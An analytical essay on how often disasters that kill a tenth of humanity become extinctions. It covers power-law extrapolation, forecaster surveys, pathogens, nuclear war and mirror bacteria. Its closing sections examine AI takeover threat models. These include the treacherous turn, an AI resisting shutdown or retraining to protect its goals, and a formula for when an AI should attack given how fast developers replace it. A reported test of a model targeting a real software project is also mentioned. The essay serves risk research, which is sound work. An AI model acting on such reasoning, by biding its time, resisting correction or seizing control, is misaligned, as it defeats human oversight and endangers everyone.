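Hanson lists distance, stockpiled wealth, intelligence, health and military strength as reasons some people would survive a disaster that kills most others. His evidence that survival can follow such a pattern is thin. He cites work on bacteria and spores under extreme shock pressure, which may not apply to people in a famine.

The case is easier to make for disease. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection, cures and other countermeasures. Extinction may also be less likely because there is often a trade-off between how deadly a pathogen is and how well it spreads. Chickenpox and one of the herpes viruses can infect more than 95 percent of a population, but that is far short of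 what extinction requires. If a disease killed all but one person in a million, 7,700 people would be left.

Transmission also slows as potential hosts die. If every infected person dies, people mix at random, and contacts fall in proportion to the number of people left, the share of people never infected by a very contagious disease is about e^(−R0), where R0 is the basic reproduction number. More than 50 million people escape infection if R0 is 5, and about 350,000 if it is 10. R0 would have to be about 16 to leave fewer than 1,000. Real populations do not mix at random, so more people would probably escape. But survivors might crowd together, and a pathogen that also lives in animals can return after it has stopped spreading between people.

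Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that extinction by disease is unlikely but give examples of how deadly disease can be. It has wiped out several amphibian species and a species of rat on Christmas Island. European diseases, often several at once, killed 86 percent of the Massachusett, 95 percent of the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98 percent of the Western Abenaki. These losses show that resistance varied too little to prevent near-total collapse in small, connected populations. Still, if 98 percent of people died today, 154 million would remain, scattered across every continent.

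Stockpiles protect people only until they run out, and isolation only while it can be maintained. A remote island that needs no imports is much safer than a city with three months of food, though people in both may survive the first month. In Hanson's example, only one in fifty of the people who survive the initial shock of a near-extinction event also survives the social collapse that follows. A danger that seeks out survivors would also make extinction more likely, because distance and hiding places would protect them less.

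### Extrapolation in practice

Several researchers have nevertheless extended power laws to the point of extinction. For terrorism, the exponent of about 1.4 comes from 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths each, analyzed in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007). The deadliest killed 2,749 people in New York City on September 11, 2001. Extending the curve to 7.7 billion deaths takes it more than six orders of magnitude beyond that attack and, with a hard cap, gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 billion a year.

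The number is nearly meaningless. Clauset and his coauthors also fitted the exponent in two-year windows and found values around 1 before 1998 and around 1.5 afterward, probably because the database started to include more domestic attacks. On a curve that starts at 12 deaths, raising the exponent from 1 to 1.5 lowers the predicted frequency by a factor of 15 at 2,749 deaths and by a factor of 25,000 at 7.7 billion. Also, no number of hijacked planes or truck bombs could kill billions of people, so the far end of the curve has to describe some other weapon, about which the data contain no information.

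Millett and Snyder-Beattie apply the method to biological weapons, in a model they call "naive power law extrapolation". For terrorism they use an exponent of 0.5 and work as follows:

1. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^−0.5, or 0.000014.
2. There is about one attack a year.
3. One in ten attacks that kill more than 5 billion people eventually leads to extinction, for example because society breaks down.
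4. The risk of extinction is therefore 0.0000014 a year, or about 1 in 700,000.

The exponent matches the one Clauset and colleagues found for chemical and biological attacks, with a standard error of 0.2. They based that fit on 19 attacks and counted the injured as well as the dead. They describe its largest value, 5,012 casualties from the sarin gas attack in Tokyo, as erroneously high. The assumed rate is also doubtful. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's sources, only the anthrax letters of 2001 were fatal, killing five people. The formula covers only attacks with at least one death, and the rate of those would be about one every 40 years.

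The calculation for war uses α = 0.41, one war every two years, a 10 percent chance that biological weapons cause the deaths, and the same 10 percent chance of extinction. The result is 5 in 10 million a year. This time the error makes the result too low. The formula (5 billion)^−0.41 sets the minimum size of a war at one death, but the exponent comes from wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. Using that minimum makes the result about 17 times higher.

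The flat 10 percent in both calculations is in effect an assumption about the cap. With 7.7 billion people and α = 0.5, the chance that an event kills nearly everyone, given that it kills 5 billion, is 81 percent under the hard cap, 26 percent under the logarithmic cap and 0.05 percent under the soft cap. Ten percent falls within this range, but so would almost any other number. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their models are rough guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and that new technology could make the true risk higher than any historical record implies.

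Estimates of extinction risk from conventional war are no more stable. In the online post *Can a war cause human extinction*, Vasco Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to the share of humanity killed in war each year. A power law gave an extinction risk of 0.012 percent a year, almost the same as an earlier estimate by Stephen Clare. A generalized Pareto curve, which can have a finite maximum, gave exactly zero. The two curves fitted the data about equally well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 99.7 percent for the power law and 99.8 percent for the generalized Pareto. Grilo took the median of all 111 results, about 1 in 16 trillion a year.

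Clare conceded that his estimate had been too high but thought Grilo had overcorrected. If the starting estimate is 1 in 16 trillion, nuclear arsenals, biological weapons research and tension between major powers would have to be absurdly strong evidence to raise the risk to a level worth discussing. He also argued that new weapons and globalization have changed the range of possible wars, so data from before 1900 may be a poor guide.

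One reason to doubt the power law for war deaths is that a war needs people to fight it. Armies, supply lines and governments would probably fail long before the last thousand people died, unless the weapons kept killing without them. Grilo's best argument against the law is weaker. Under the law, a war that kills at least 8 billion people is as likely to kill at least 80 billion as a war that kills at least 800 million is to kill at least 8 billion. Killing 80 billion is impossible, so an uncapped law must be wrong at some point. But a hard cap counts any such war as extinction, and if a larger nominal toll means a stronger event, a war ten times stronger than needed to kill everyone is at least conceivable.

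A third estimate, which the same post quotes from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead*, gives a war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people. That again depends on the power law holding up to that death toll. Taking the median of many curves does not solve the problem, because the result depends on which curves happen to be in the software library, and one pessimistic curve can determine an average. The range from zero to 0.012 percent is more informative than any single number within it.

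The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes how researchers go on to calculate the value of reducing extinction risk. He argues that they often use cumulative risk where they should use the risk in a particular period, ignore background risk from other sources or later times, and neglect how populations change. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, for example, assume that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, but if their estimate of 1 in 700,000 a year for terrorism held throughout, the chance of extinction over that time would be about 90 percent. Preventing one catastrophe this century would therefore save a much shorter expected future than they assume. This objection would apply even if the probability of extinction had been extrapolated perfectly.

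### Dragon kings

Extending a curve can also make the largest events look rarer than they are. A single power law suggests that one process produces disasters of all sizes, so that a giant epidemic is a small one that kept growing. Wheatley and Sornette question this for several types of disaster besides epidemics. In the events they call dragon kings, another mechanism, often a feedback loop, amplifies the disaster, as wartime troop movements and censorship did for the 1918 influenza.

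Stock markets are a clearer example of feedback. Wheatley and Sornette identified outliers in American futures contracts, the largest of which was the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. Prices normally respond partly to news and partly to earlier trades. In a crash of this kind, nearly every trade is a reaction to earlier trades, so selling leads to more selling.

They also studied 184 accidents and incidents at nuclear plants. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, expected to cost $170 billion, accounts for 60 percent of the total damage. In a ranking by radiation released, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym form a cluster well above the line that fits the rest. Wheatley and Sornette suggest that releases above some threshold turn into runaway disasters.

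The statistical evidence for dragon kings is not decisive. Among the 15 largest radiation releases, two of the researchers' tests identified the four accidents as outliers and two did not, though the researchers argue that the first two are better at detecting clusters. In simulations with 30 events and no true outliers, tests designed to give a false alarm 10 percent of the time did so 30 to 50 percent of the time when the underlying distribution had a somewhat fatter tail than the tests assumed. An apparent dragon king may therefore be an ordinary event from a badly fitted distribution. Evidence that a separate mechanism produced an event, as with the 1918 influenza, is more convincing than the event's distance from the fitted line.

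Even a rare second mechanism could account for most of the risk of extinction. Under the soft cap with α = 0.62, the fitted law gives an extinction ratio of 0.0014 percent. Suppose that one in a hundred of the disasters that kill a tenth of humanity also triggers another process that kills all the survivors. The extinction ratio is then about 1 percent, roughly 700 times higher, and almost none of it comes from the original power law. Better data on small and medium disasters would therefore barely improve the estimate. Research into whether any such process exists, and how it could reach the survivors, would help more.

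## Which risks have smaller versions

The hypothetical process in the previous section turns a few ordinary disasters into extinctions, but some dangers may cause extinction almost every time they occur. If an experiment could set the whole atmosphere on fire, for example, the fire would not stop after killing a tenth of humanity.

### Measuring how all-or-nothing a risk is

Every extinction also kills at least a tenth of humanity, so over any given period the extinction ratio is roughly a simple fraction:

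extinction ratio = P(everyone dies) / P(at least a tenth of humanity dies)

When the ratio is 50 percent, extinction is as likely as a lesser catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. That is a convenient threshold for calling a risk all-or-nothing, but the ratio can take any value and has no natural boundary.

*Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* treats existential risk as the product of two probabilities: that an event occurs, and that it is severe enough. The extinction ratio is the second probability when the event is the death of a tenth of humanity. The second probability is lower if the event is defined more broadly. For example, a war in which someone uses a nuclear weapon is much less likely to end in extinction than a nuclear war that has already killed 800 million people, because many nuclear wars would stop after a few explosions. Two published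 severity estimates are therefore comparable only if they define the event the same way.

A high extinction ratio is different from a fat tail. With Cirillo and Taleb's exponent for epidemics, the ratio was 24 percent under a hard cap but 0.0014 percent under a soft one. An all-or-nothing risk may also have no tail in the usual sense. For example, a danger that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and otherwise does nothing has only two possible outcomes.

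A danger can be unprecedented without being all-or-nothing. The atomic bomb was new in 1945, and the two dropped on Japan that year destroyed two cities but not the rest of the world. Every danger, including car crashes, either causes human extinction or doesn't, so we can't use that fact to judge how likely the outcomes in between are.

The ratio ignores every event that kills less than a tenth of humanity. A danger could kill thousands of people every few years and only rarely kill a tenth of humanity, but nearly always go on to kill everyone when it did. It would have a high extinction ratio and many smaller versions. To know whether people will get a warning, we also need to know the chance of much smaller events.

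### A dispute about missing catastrophes

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 online post by a researcher who writes as MichaelA, discusses *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years include 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers caused by human activity, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics.

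A commenter called Tobias thought these numbers were too high, because extinction seemed very hard to achieve when there are always people in remote villages and submarines. Tobias also argued that if engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers each had a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, events of the same kind that killed about 10 percent of people should be much more frequent, yet nobody has seen any.

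Richard Ngo replied that he would expect small engineered pandemics only once genetic engineering was widespread, so their absence to date was weak evidence. MichaelA agreed, and added that Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. A few thousand survivors in remote villages might never recover, or a lesser disaster might later kill them.

Another commenter disputed the premise, writing that only some dangers have "common mini-versions". Natural pandemics have them, but AI and physics accidents probably do not. Whether engineered pandemics have them would depend on how much harder it is to design a disease that kills everyone than one that kills a tenth of people, and on what the designers want.

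The same commenter tried to reduce Tobias's argument to absurdity. If events that kill 10 percent of people must be much more common than those that kill everyone, then events that kill 1 percent must be much more common still, and so on. We do not see a stream of unknown dangers killing 0.1 percent of humanity, so the chance that an unknown danger kills everyone would have to be tiny. The commenter found that implausible and thought the same reasoning would have failed badly in 1917 and 1944.

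Neither half of this argument is very convincing. Tobias pointed out that new dangers do kill on that scale. Road accidents killed about 60 million people in the twentieth century, perhaps 0.5 percent of everyone alive during it, and few people in 1900 would have predicted that. MichaelA objected to choosing the years in hindsight. Someone in 1917 who expected a pandemic as bad as the 1918 influenza once every two centuries would have put the chance of one in 1918 at 0.5 percent. That could have been a good forecast even though the pandemic came.

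The commenter dropped an initial claim, based on the narrow band of asteroid sizes discussed earlier, that killing a tenth of people should be less likely than killing everyone. It conflicts with Ord's figures, which put the chance of an impact in an average century at 1 in 6,000 for asteroids 1 to 10 km wide and 1 in 1.5 million for larger ones. The commenter also conceded that natural pandemics and nuclear weapons had been poor examples, and that the main problem with Tobias's argument was the one Ngo raised, that most unknown dangers are new things that have not arisen yet.

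The commenter argued more convincingly that a danger with frequent smaller versions does not stay unknown for long, because people notice them. Existing dangers that nobody has noticed should therefore be less likely than known dangers to have frequent smaller versions. MichaelA accepted this but thought most of the unknown risk comes from technologies that do not exist yet, to which the argument doesn't apply.

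MichaelA still considered it a good default to expect small versions of a risk before large ones. Weapons became more destructive step by step, and there was one atomic bomb before there were thousands. A specific argument can override this default, for instance that an AI system might avoid doing any harm until it was sure of winning, but the case for an exception then depends on how good that argument is.

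### When an absence of smaller disasters is evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what was at stake in this dispute. Suppose a danger causes extinction at an average rate of λ per year and has an extinction ratio of ρ. Catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity then occur at a rate of λ/ρ, and those that leave survivors at a rate of λ(1 − ρ)/ρ. If they strike independently of each other, the chance of seeing none of the survivable ones in T years is

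P(none in T years) = e^(−λT(1−ρ)/ρ)

Under one hypothesis, the danger has about a 3 percent chance of causing extinction per century, so λ is 0.0003. Under another, λ is a hundred times smaller. Someone who starts out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely, and then sees no survivable catastrophe, should revise those probabilities as follows.

| Extinction ratio | Years without a survivable catastrophe | Chance of this if the risk is 3% per century | Revised chance that the risk is 3% per century |
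|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 23% | 19% |
| 10% | 50 | 87% | 47% |
| 50% | 50 | 99% | Just under 50% |
| 1% | 2 | 94% | 49% |

Tobias's inference works in the first row. It fails in the third row because the danger has few smaller versions, as the anonymous commenter replied, and in the fourth because the danger is too new, as Ngo replied.

The table's figures depend on knowing the extinction ratio, which we don't know for a new danger. Suppose ratios of 1 and 50 percent are also equally likely at the start. After 50 quiet years, the chance that the risk is high falls from 50 to 38 percent, and the chance that the ratio is 50 percent rises from 50 to 62 percent. MichaelA likewise argued that the absence of smaller disasters should make us think partly that the danger is unlikely and partly that it lacks smaller versions.

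Much smaller events can be far more informative. In the last row, catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity occur about three times a century. If sizes below a tenth follow a power law with α = 1, events that kill 0.1 percent of humanity are a hundred times as common, or about three a year. The probability of two years without one would then be only 1 in 400, so two such years would nearly rule out the high risk. People can therefore detect even a new danger quickly, provided that it has much smaller versions and that they can recognize them.

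It can be hard to tell whether a risk has smaller versions, because the answer depends on which events we count as the same danger. The influenza pandemic of 1977 killed about 700,000 people by common estimates, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If so, it was a smaller version of a pandemic caused by research. But nobody had engineered that virus to be more dangerous, so it is not a smaller version of an engineered pandemic. Nuclear weapons raise the same problem, because we can treat them as a leap into a new category or as part of a long trend in explosives.

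### Physics accidents

Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether the explosion could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the nitrogen in the air. They concluded that the burning gas would lose energy faster than fusion produced it, so any reaction would die out.

A reaction that burns the air would spread like a chain of infections. It would die out close to where it started if conditions were below a threshold, and consume all the fuel if they were above it. For it to burn a continent's air and then go out, conditions would have to be almost exactly at the threshold, just as epidemics come in all sizes only when R0 is very close to 1.

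People have also worried that a particle collider might create a black hole that swallows the Earth, or trigger the decay of empty space into a more stable state. This decay would spread at nearly the speed of light and leave no survivors anywhere near us, so its extinction ratio is essentially 100 percent. A collider can also injure its staff, for example through a liquid helium leak, but we can't learn anything about either danger from an ordinary industrial accident.

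Physics accidents, such as a particle collider creating a black hole that destroys the Earth, are probably the purest all-or-nothing risk and also among the least likely. There are no smaller accidents to study, so the evidence that colliders are safe has to come from elsewhere. Cosmic rays with more energy than any collider produces have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to record its destruction, but the Moon's survival does not have this problem in the case of black holes.

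### A nearby supernova

An exploding star could cause a catastrophe of almost any size, because the dose of radiation depends on the star's distance, even though the radiation would reach the whole planet. The main threat is damage to the ozone layer, which would let in more ultraviolet light and could ruin harvests.

The number of stars within a distance d of Earth grows roughly as d³, so the rate of supernovae within that distance does too. The radiation that reaches Earth from each supernova falls as d^−2. A dose of at least F therefore requires a supernova within a distance proportional to F^(−1/2). The chance of that is proportional to F^(−3/2), so doses follow a power law with α = 1.5.

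If a supernova at distance d₁ kills a tenth of humanity and one at a shorter distance d₂ kills everyone, the extinction ratio is (d₂/d₁)³. If d₂ is half of d₁, the ratio is 12.5 percent. For the ratio to reach 50 percent, a dose only 1.6 times the one that kills a tenth of humanity would have to kill everyone. That is hard to believe, because a supernova would kill largely through famine.

Supernovae have many smaller versions, but most, including the many that astronomers have observed, are too far away to harm Earth. A middle-sized catastrophe would require a star to explode within a narrow range of distances from Earth. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from any exploding star at 1 in a billion per century.

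### Nuclear war

How many people a nuclear war kills depends first on how many weapons the two sides use, and leaders can in principle stop at any point. The next factor is soot from burning cities, which could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the ground, an effect known as nuclear winter. A war between India and Pakistan would burn fewer cities than one between the United States and Russia and would cause a milder "nuclear autumn". It is therefore easy to describe middle-sized catastrophes, such as a regional war or a larger one that stops early.

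A nuclear war between superpowers could in principle be any size, but intermediate sizes may be unlikely. During the Cold War, each superpower threatened to answer any attack with its full arsenal, and the threat worked partly because people did not expect a limited war to stay limited. If they were right, most such wars would involve either a handful of explosions or thousands, and a record of small events would be little help in estimating the chance of a full exchange.

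But the upper peak need not be extinction. Some people might survive a nuclear winter, because cooling would vary between regions and some countries grow far more food than they eat, although the commenters under MichaelA's post thought it might plausibly kill everyone. The death toll from nuclear war could therefore jump from thousands to billions and the extinction ratio could still be low, because the gap in the distribution is below a tenth of humanity.

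### Engineered pathogens

An engineered disease would probably cause middle-sized catastrophes unless its makers took special care to avoid them. An uncontrolled disease with an R0 of 2 would infect about 80 percent of people. Any fatality rate from one in eight to 100 percent would then kill at least a tenth of humanity without causing extinction, because about a fifth of people would never be infected.

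Vaccines, closed borders and inherited resistance would widen the range of outcomes further, for the reasons Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave. MichaelA adds that a pathogen can't seek out the people it has missed. For the extinction ratio to be high, someone would have to find those people and keep attacking until nobody was left. Few groups have ever wanted to kill everyone, and a group with more limited aims, or one that released a pathogen by accident, would have no reason to choose the deadliest design.

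The history of such attacks is a poor guide to how large future ones will be. As Ngo pointed out, the technology is only now spreading, so the record we have is closer to the two-year row of the table than to the fifty-year rows.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of its main building blocks, and mirror bacteria would use the opposite one. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and in 2024 a group of 38 scientists recommended against making them.

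Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognize their targets largely by shape, so they might not recognize a mirror cell. Mirror bacteria would have trouble digesting most of the food around them, but they might be able to live on nutrients that are symmetrical.

The number of mirror bacteria released hardly matters. A spill of billions of cells would not spread if they cannot grow outside the laboratory, but a few cells may be enough to cause a catastrophe if they can grow almost anywhere, because nothing would eat them and they could spread for decades through soil, crops and animals. As with the risk of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere, most of the probability is on either catastrophe or almost no harm, with little on anything in between.

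A middle-sized outcome is easier to imagine for mirror bacteria than in the physics case. The bacteria might thrive only in warm, wet soil, infect only some crops, or sicken only people with weak immune systems. Some antibiotics should still work because they are symmetrical, and people can filter air and grow food indoors. Mirror bacteria probably have a higher extinction ratio than an ordinary engineered virus, but nobody has a reliable estimate.

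### What forecasters expect

Few forecasters have been asked directly for an extinction ratio, but it can be calculated wherever the same people estimated both the chance of a very large catastrophe and the chance of extinction.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll at a conference in Oxford. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that each danger would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. A billion was then about 15 percent of humanity, so the resulting ratio is close but not identical to the extinction ratio.

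The median answers fall much more steeply with the death toll for natural pandemics than for superintelligent AI. For natural pandemics, they fall from 60 percent for a million deaths to 5 percent for a billion and 0.05 percent for extinction. For superintelligent AI, they are 10 percent, 5 percent and 5 percent. Taken literally, the AI answers imply that an AI that killed a billion people would be certain to kill everyone.

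The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a more careful exercise, a tournament held from June to October 2022 for experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, though another account reverses the last two numbers. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

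| Danger | Forecasters (medians, by 2100) | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Oxford survey, 2008 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| AI | Tournament experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Engineered pandemic | Oxford survey, 2008 | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Engineered pandemic | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear war | Oxford survey, 2008 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
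| Nuclear war | Superforecasters, 2022 | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Natural pandemic | Oxford survey, 2008 | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Natural pandemic | Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

AI has the highest ratio in both exercises and natural pandemics the lowest, which is consistent with the argument about smaller versions. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of almost six, but their ratios for AI are similar.

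Yet on these figures, an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would stop short of extinction three or four times out of five. One possible reason is that people might misuse AI without wanting to kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out another, which is that failed takeover attempts might also kill many people. A successful takeover might also leave most people alive, which would make it all-or-nothing for control of the future but not for deaths. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50 percent than to 99 percent.

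### Why these numbers are weak evidence

Dividing the median chance of extinction by the median chance of catastrophe can give a ratio that no forecaster believes. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 5 and 10 percent and the chance of extinction at 0.9, 0.01 and 1 percent. The medians are 5 and 0.9 percent, which gives a ratio of 18 percent. The forecasters' own ratios are 90, 0.2 and 10 percent. The table could hide a similar split between people who think AI risk is all-or-nothing and people who don't.

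The extinction figures are also so small that the ratios depend on distinctions people can hardly make. Nobody has much practice telling a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the difference would change the ratio for engineered pandemics tenfold. In the Oxford survey the problem is rounding, since someone who thought an AI catastrophe had a 6 percent chance and extinction a 4 percent chance may well have written 5 percent for both.

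*The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups in the tournament discussed the dangers but failed to converge on most of them, although the organizers had hoped that team competition and cash prizes would bring the groups together. The participants in Oxford had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, so they may have been more worried than most people who know the subject.

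The AI forecasts are also old. The tournament closed on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Its median forecaster expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company had already spent more than that on GPT-4. Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI so badly may still have been right about how likely a catastrophe is compared with extinction, but there is less reason to trust them. The forecasting site Metaculus later put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 4 percent, between the two groups' estimates, but without a matching figure for extinction, we can't calculate the ratio.

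Combining estimates from different people does not help. Dividing Ord's 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by the superforecasters' figure for a mere catastrophe would give a ratio above 400 percent. Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* that Ord doesn't provide enough support for that estimate or his estimate for natural pandemics. Ord allows that each of his numbers could easily be off by a factor of three, and MichaelA suspects a factor of 10 to 50 would be more realistic.

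Fitted curves can also produce a ratio, but they bring back the problem of the cap. Braumoeller's estimate in *Can a war cause human extinction* gives any one war a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as deadly as the Second World War. Combined with the 3 in 10,000 chance of a war killing 8 billion people, this implies an α of about 0.5 and an extinction ratio of about 30 percent for war. That is more than twice the 13 percent implied by the Oxford survey's medians for all wars.

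Grilo puts the chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 1 in 170 billion a year. The superforecasters' median works out to roughly 1 in 100,000 a year, more than a million times higher. Because the estimates differ so much, the order of the dangers in the table deserves more weight than any of the ratios. Even the order could change if someone made a better argument about how one of the dangers would kill the last survivors.

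## The argument that unaligned AI is all-or-nothing, premise by premise

Forecasts imply a higher extinction ratio for AI than for any other danger, but they don't explain why an AI that had killed a tenth of humanity would carry on. The explanation comes from an argument about how a capable system with goals of its own would behave. Nick Bostrom set it out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of it in their 2025 book. It has four premises:

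1. An AI able to kill a large part of humanity could also defeat the rest.
2. It would have reason to, because people could interfere with its goals.
3. It would avoid smaller attacks that exposed it before it could win.
4. People could not recover afterward.

If all four premises are true, an unaligned AI would do little harm until it took over, and people would then permanently lose control of the future.

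A pathogen has no goals for people to obstruct. It evolves, but selection favors variants that spread well, which aren't necessarily the ones that reach the last isolated village. An intelligent adversary could look for the people it had missed and try another method. If each round found and killed 99 percent of those still alive, four rounds would reduce 8 billion people to 80. Deaths would therefore be much harder to limit than in a pandemic.

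### Killing many people and defeating everyone

An AI might defeat humanity by being so much more capable than people that it could manipulate them and invent overpowering technologies. The Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined* adds that AIs with only human-level ability might also do so, by quickly coming to rival human civilization in numbers and resources. A billion copies running at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 100 billion people, about twelve times the world's population.

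Even if an AI could eventually win, it might first pass through a stage where it could kill a tenth of humanity but not defeat the rest. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long. Within a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A shorter intermediate stage would leave less time for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. If AIs caused such disasters once every ten years on average during that stage, the chance of at least one would be 26 percent for a three-year stage and 2.5 percent for a three-month stage.

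The main weakness of the first premise is that killing people and defeating them take different skills. MIRI itself expects weak AIs to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. A system brilliant at virology but naive about politics could start a terrible pandemic and still lose. Until machines can supply all the electricity, spare parts and chips an AI needs, one that killed everyone would also soon stop working. There could therefore be a long period in which an AI could kill a billion people but would still need the survivors to keep it running.

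*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a post by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity, questions whether there has to be a sharp break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that can take over. Its example is billions of fast copies of an AI, each about as capable as a smart person. Together they would outclass humanity, but no single copy could take over, so developers could test and retrain the model before running it at scale. The copies could then watch each other for bad behavior.

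The author admits that it is contentious whether developers could make each copy as decent as a reasonable person. Commenters also doubted that one copy's good behavior would carry over to a society of billions, since language models that talk only to each other for a long time already drift into very strange output. The author also concedes that developers would probably go on to build more unified minds, which would probably be more dangerous.

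So the first premise is plausible for an AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, but doubtful for earlier systems. Whether those systems would cause disasters depends on what they would attempt, the subject of the third premise.

### Why people would be in the way

MIRI illustrates the second premise with Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but keeps trying to win whatever the opponent does. An AI that can complete long tasks despite surprises needs similar persistence. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. People can also switch the system off or give it a new goal, and either would usually prevent it from achieving the old one. It would therefore have a reason to resist both, even without any instinct for self-preservation.

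This gives an AI a reason to stop people from interfering, but not necessarily a reason to kill them. Some critics argue that AIs could become far richer than people by selling their work, and would want strong property rights to protect them from other AIs. On this view, robbing or killing humanity would leave them worse off.

The usual reply is that people would not stay useful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of their book's online supplement, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. On the *Clearer Thinking* podcast, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect. An AI might therefore kill everyone without seeing most of them as a threat.

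Even slight concern for humans might be enough to prevent this. The Earth receives only about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could leave the planet to us while giving up almost nothing. It would be giving up much more at the start, when it could build only on the Earth.

*But why would the AI kill us?* compares people to horses, some of which are still around because people like them, even though horses are no longer economically useful. It argues that an AI that cared about humans in that way would not kill us, but that nobody knows how to build one. But the number of horses and mules in the United States still fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, mostly because people stopped breeding them. A similar fall in the human population would do great harm without causing extinction.

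### Waiting until it can win

Bostrom called the third premise the "treacherous turn". A weak AI with bad goals would cooperate, because people would shut it down if it didn't, and it would turn on them once it was strong enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the supplement, argues that a superintelligence would give no warning, so any AI disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. It also argues that we shouldn't expect damage to grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

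How long an AI would wait depends on what it stood to lose by waiting. Suppose its odds of winning, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, grow at a rate g. Suppose also that developers shut down, retrain or replace such systems at a constant rate h. An AI that plans to attack at time t then has an overall chance of success of

e^(−ht) · s(t)

where s(t) is the chance that an attack at time t would succeed. Waiting makes the second factor grow at a rate of g(1 − s) and the first shrink at a rate of h. The best time to attack is when these rates are equal:

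s = 1 − h/g

An AI that followed this rule would fail in a share h/g of its attempts.

| Chance per year that developers replace the system | Chance of winning at which it attacks, if its odds grow tenfold a year | The same, if its odds double each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 85% |
| 30% | 85% | 49% |
| 50% | 70% | Attacks at once |
| 80% | 30% | Attacks at once |

A patient AI with little to fear would wait until it was almost sure to win, as in the third premise. But an AI that expected developers to replace it soon would have reason to gamble on poor odds. The second premise therefore weakens the third, because a system that treats retraining as a threat to its goals would risk too much by waiting long for a better chance. Developers now replace models quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by June the US government was restricting access to Mythos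 5, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026).

The model leaves out two possibilities that would change the result. If an AI expected its successors to share its goals, it would lose little by being replaced and could wait to attack. An AI might also overestimate its chances, in which case it would attack too early and fail more often than h/g.

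Early failures also become more likely when there are many different systems. If 100 systems each independently had a 1 percent chance of making a rash attempt, the chance of at least one attempt would be 63 percent. Copies of a single model would not act independently. A commenter discussing *The Problem* on the online forum LessWrong estimated that three years of working with near-human AIs before they became superintelligent would make a takeover about a third as likely.

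Most failed attempts might kill too few people to affect the extinction ratio, but they could still serve as warnings. The third premise therefore matters most for whether people would have warning of a catastrophe.

### An attack on a real software project

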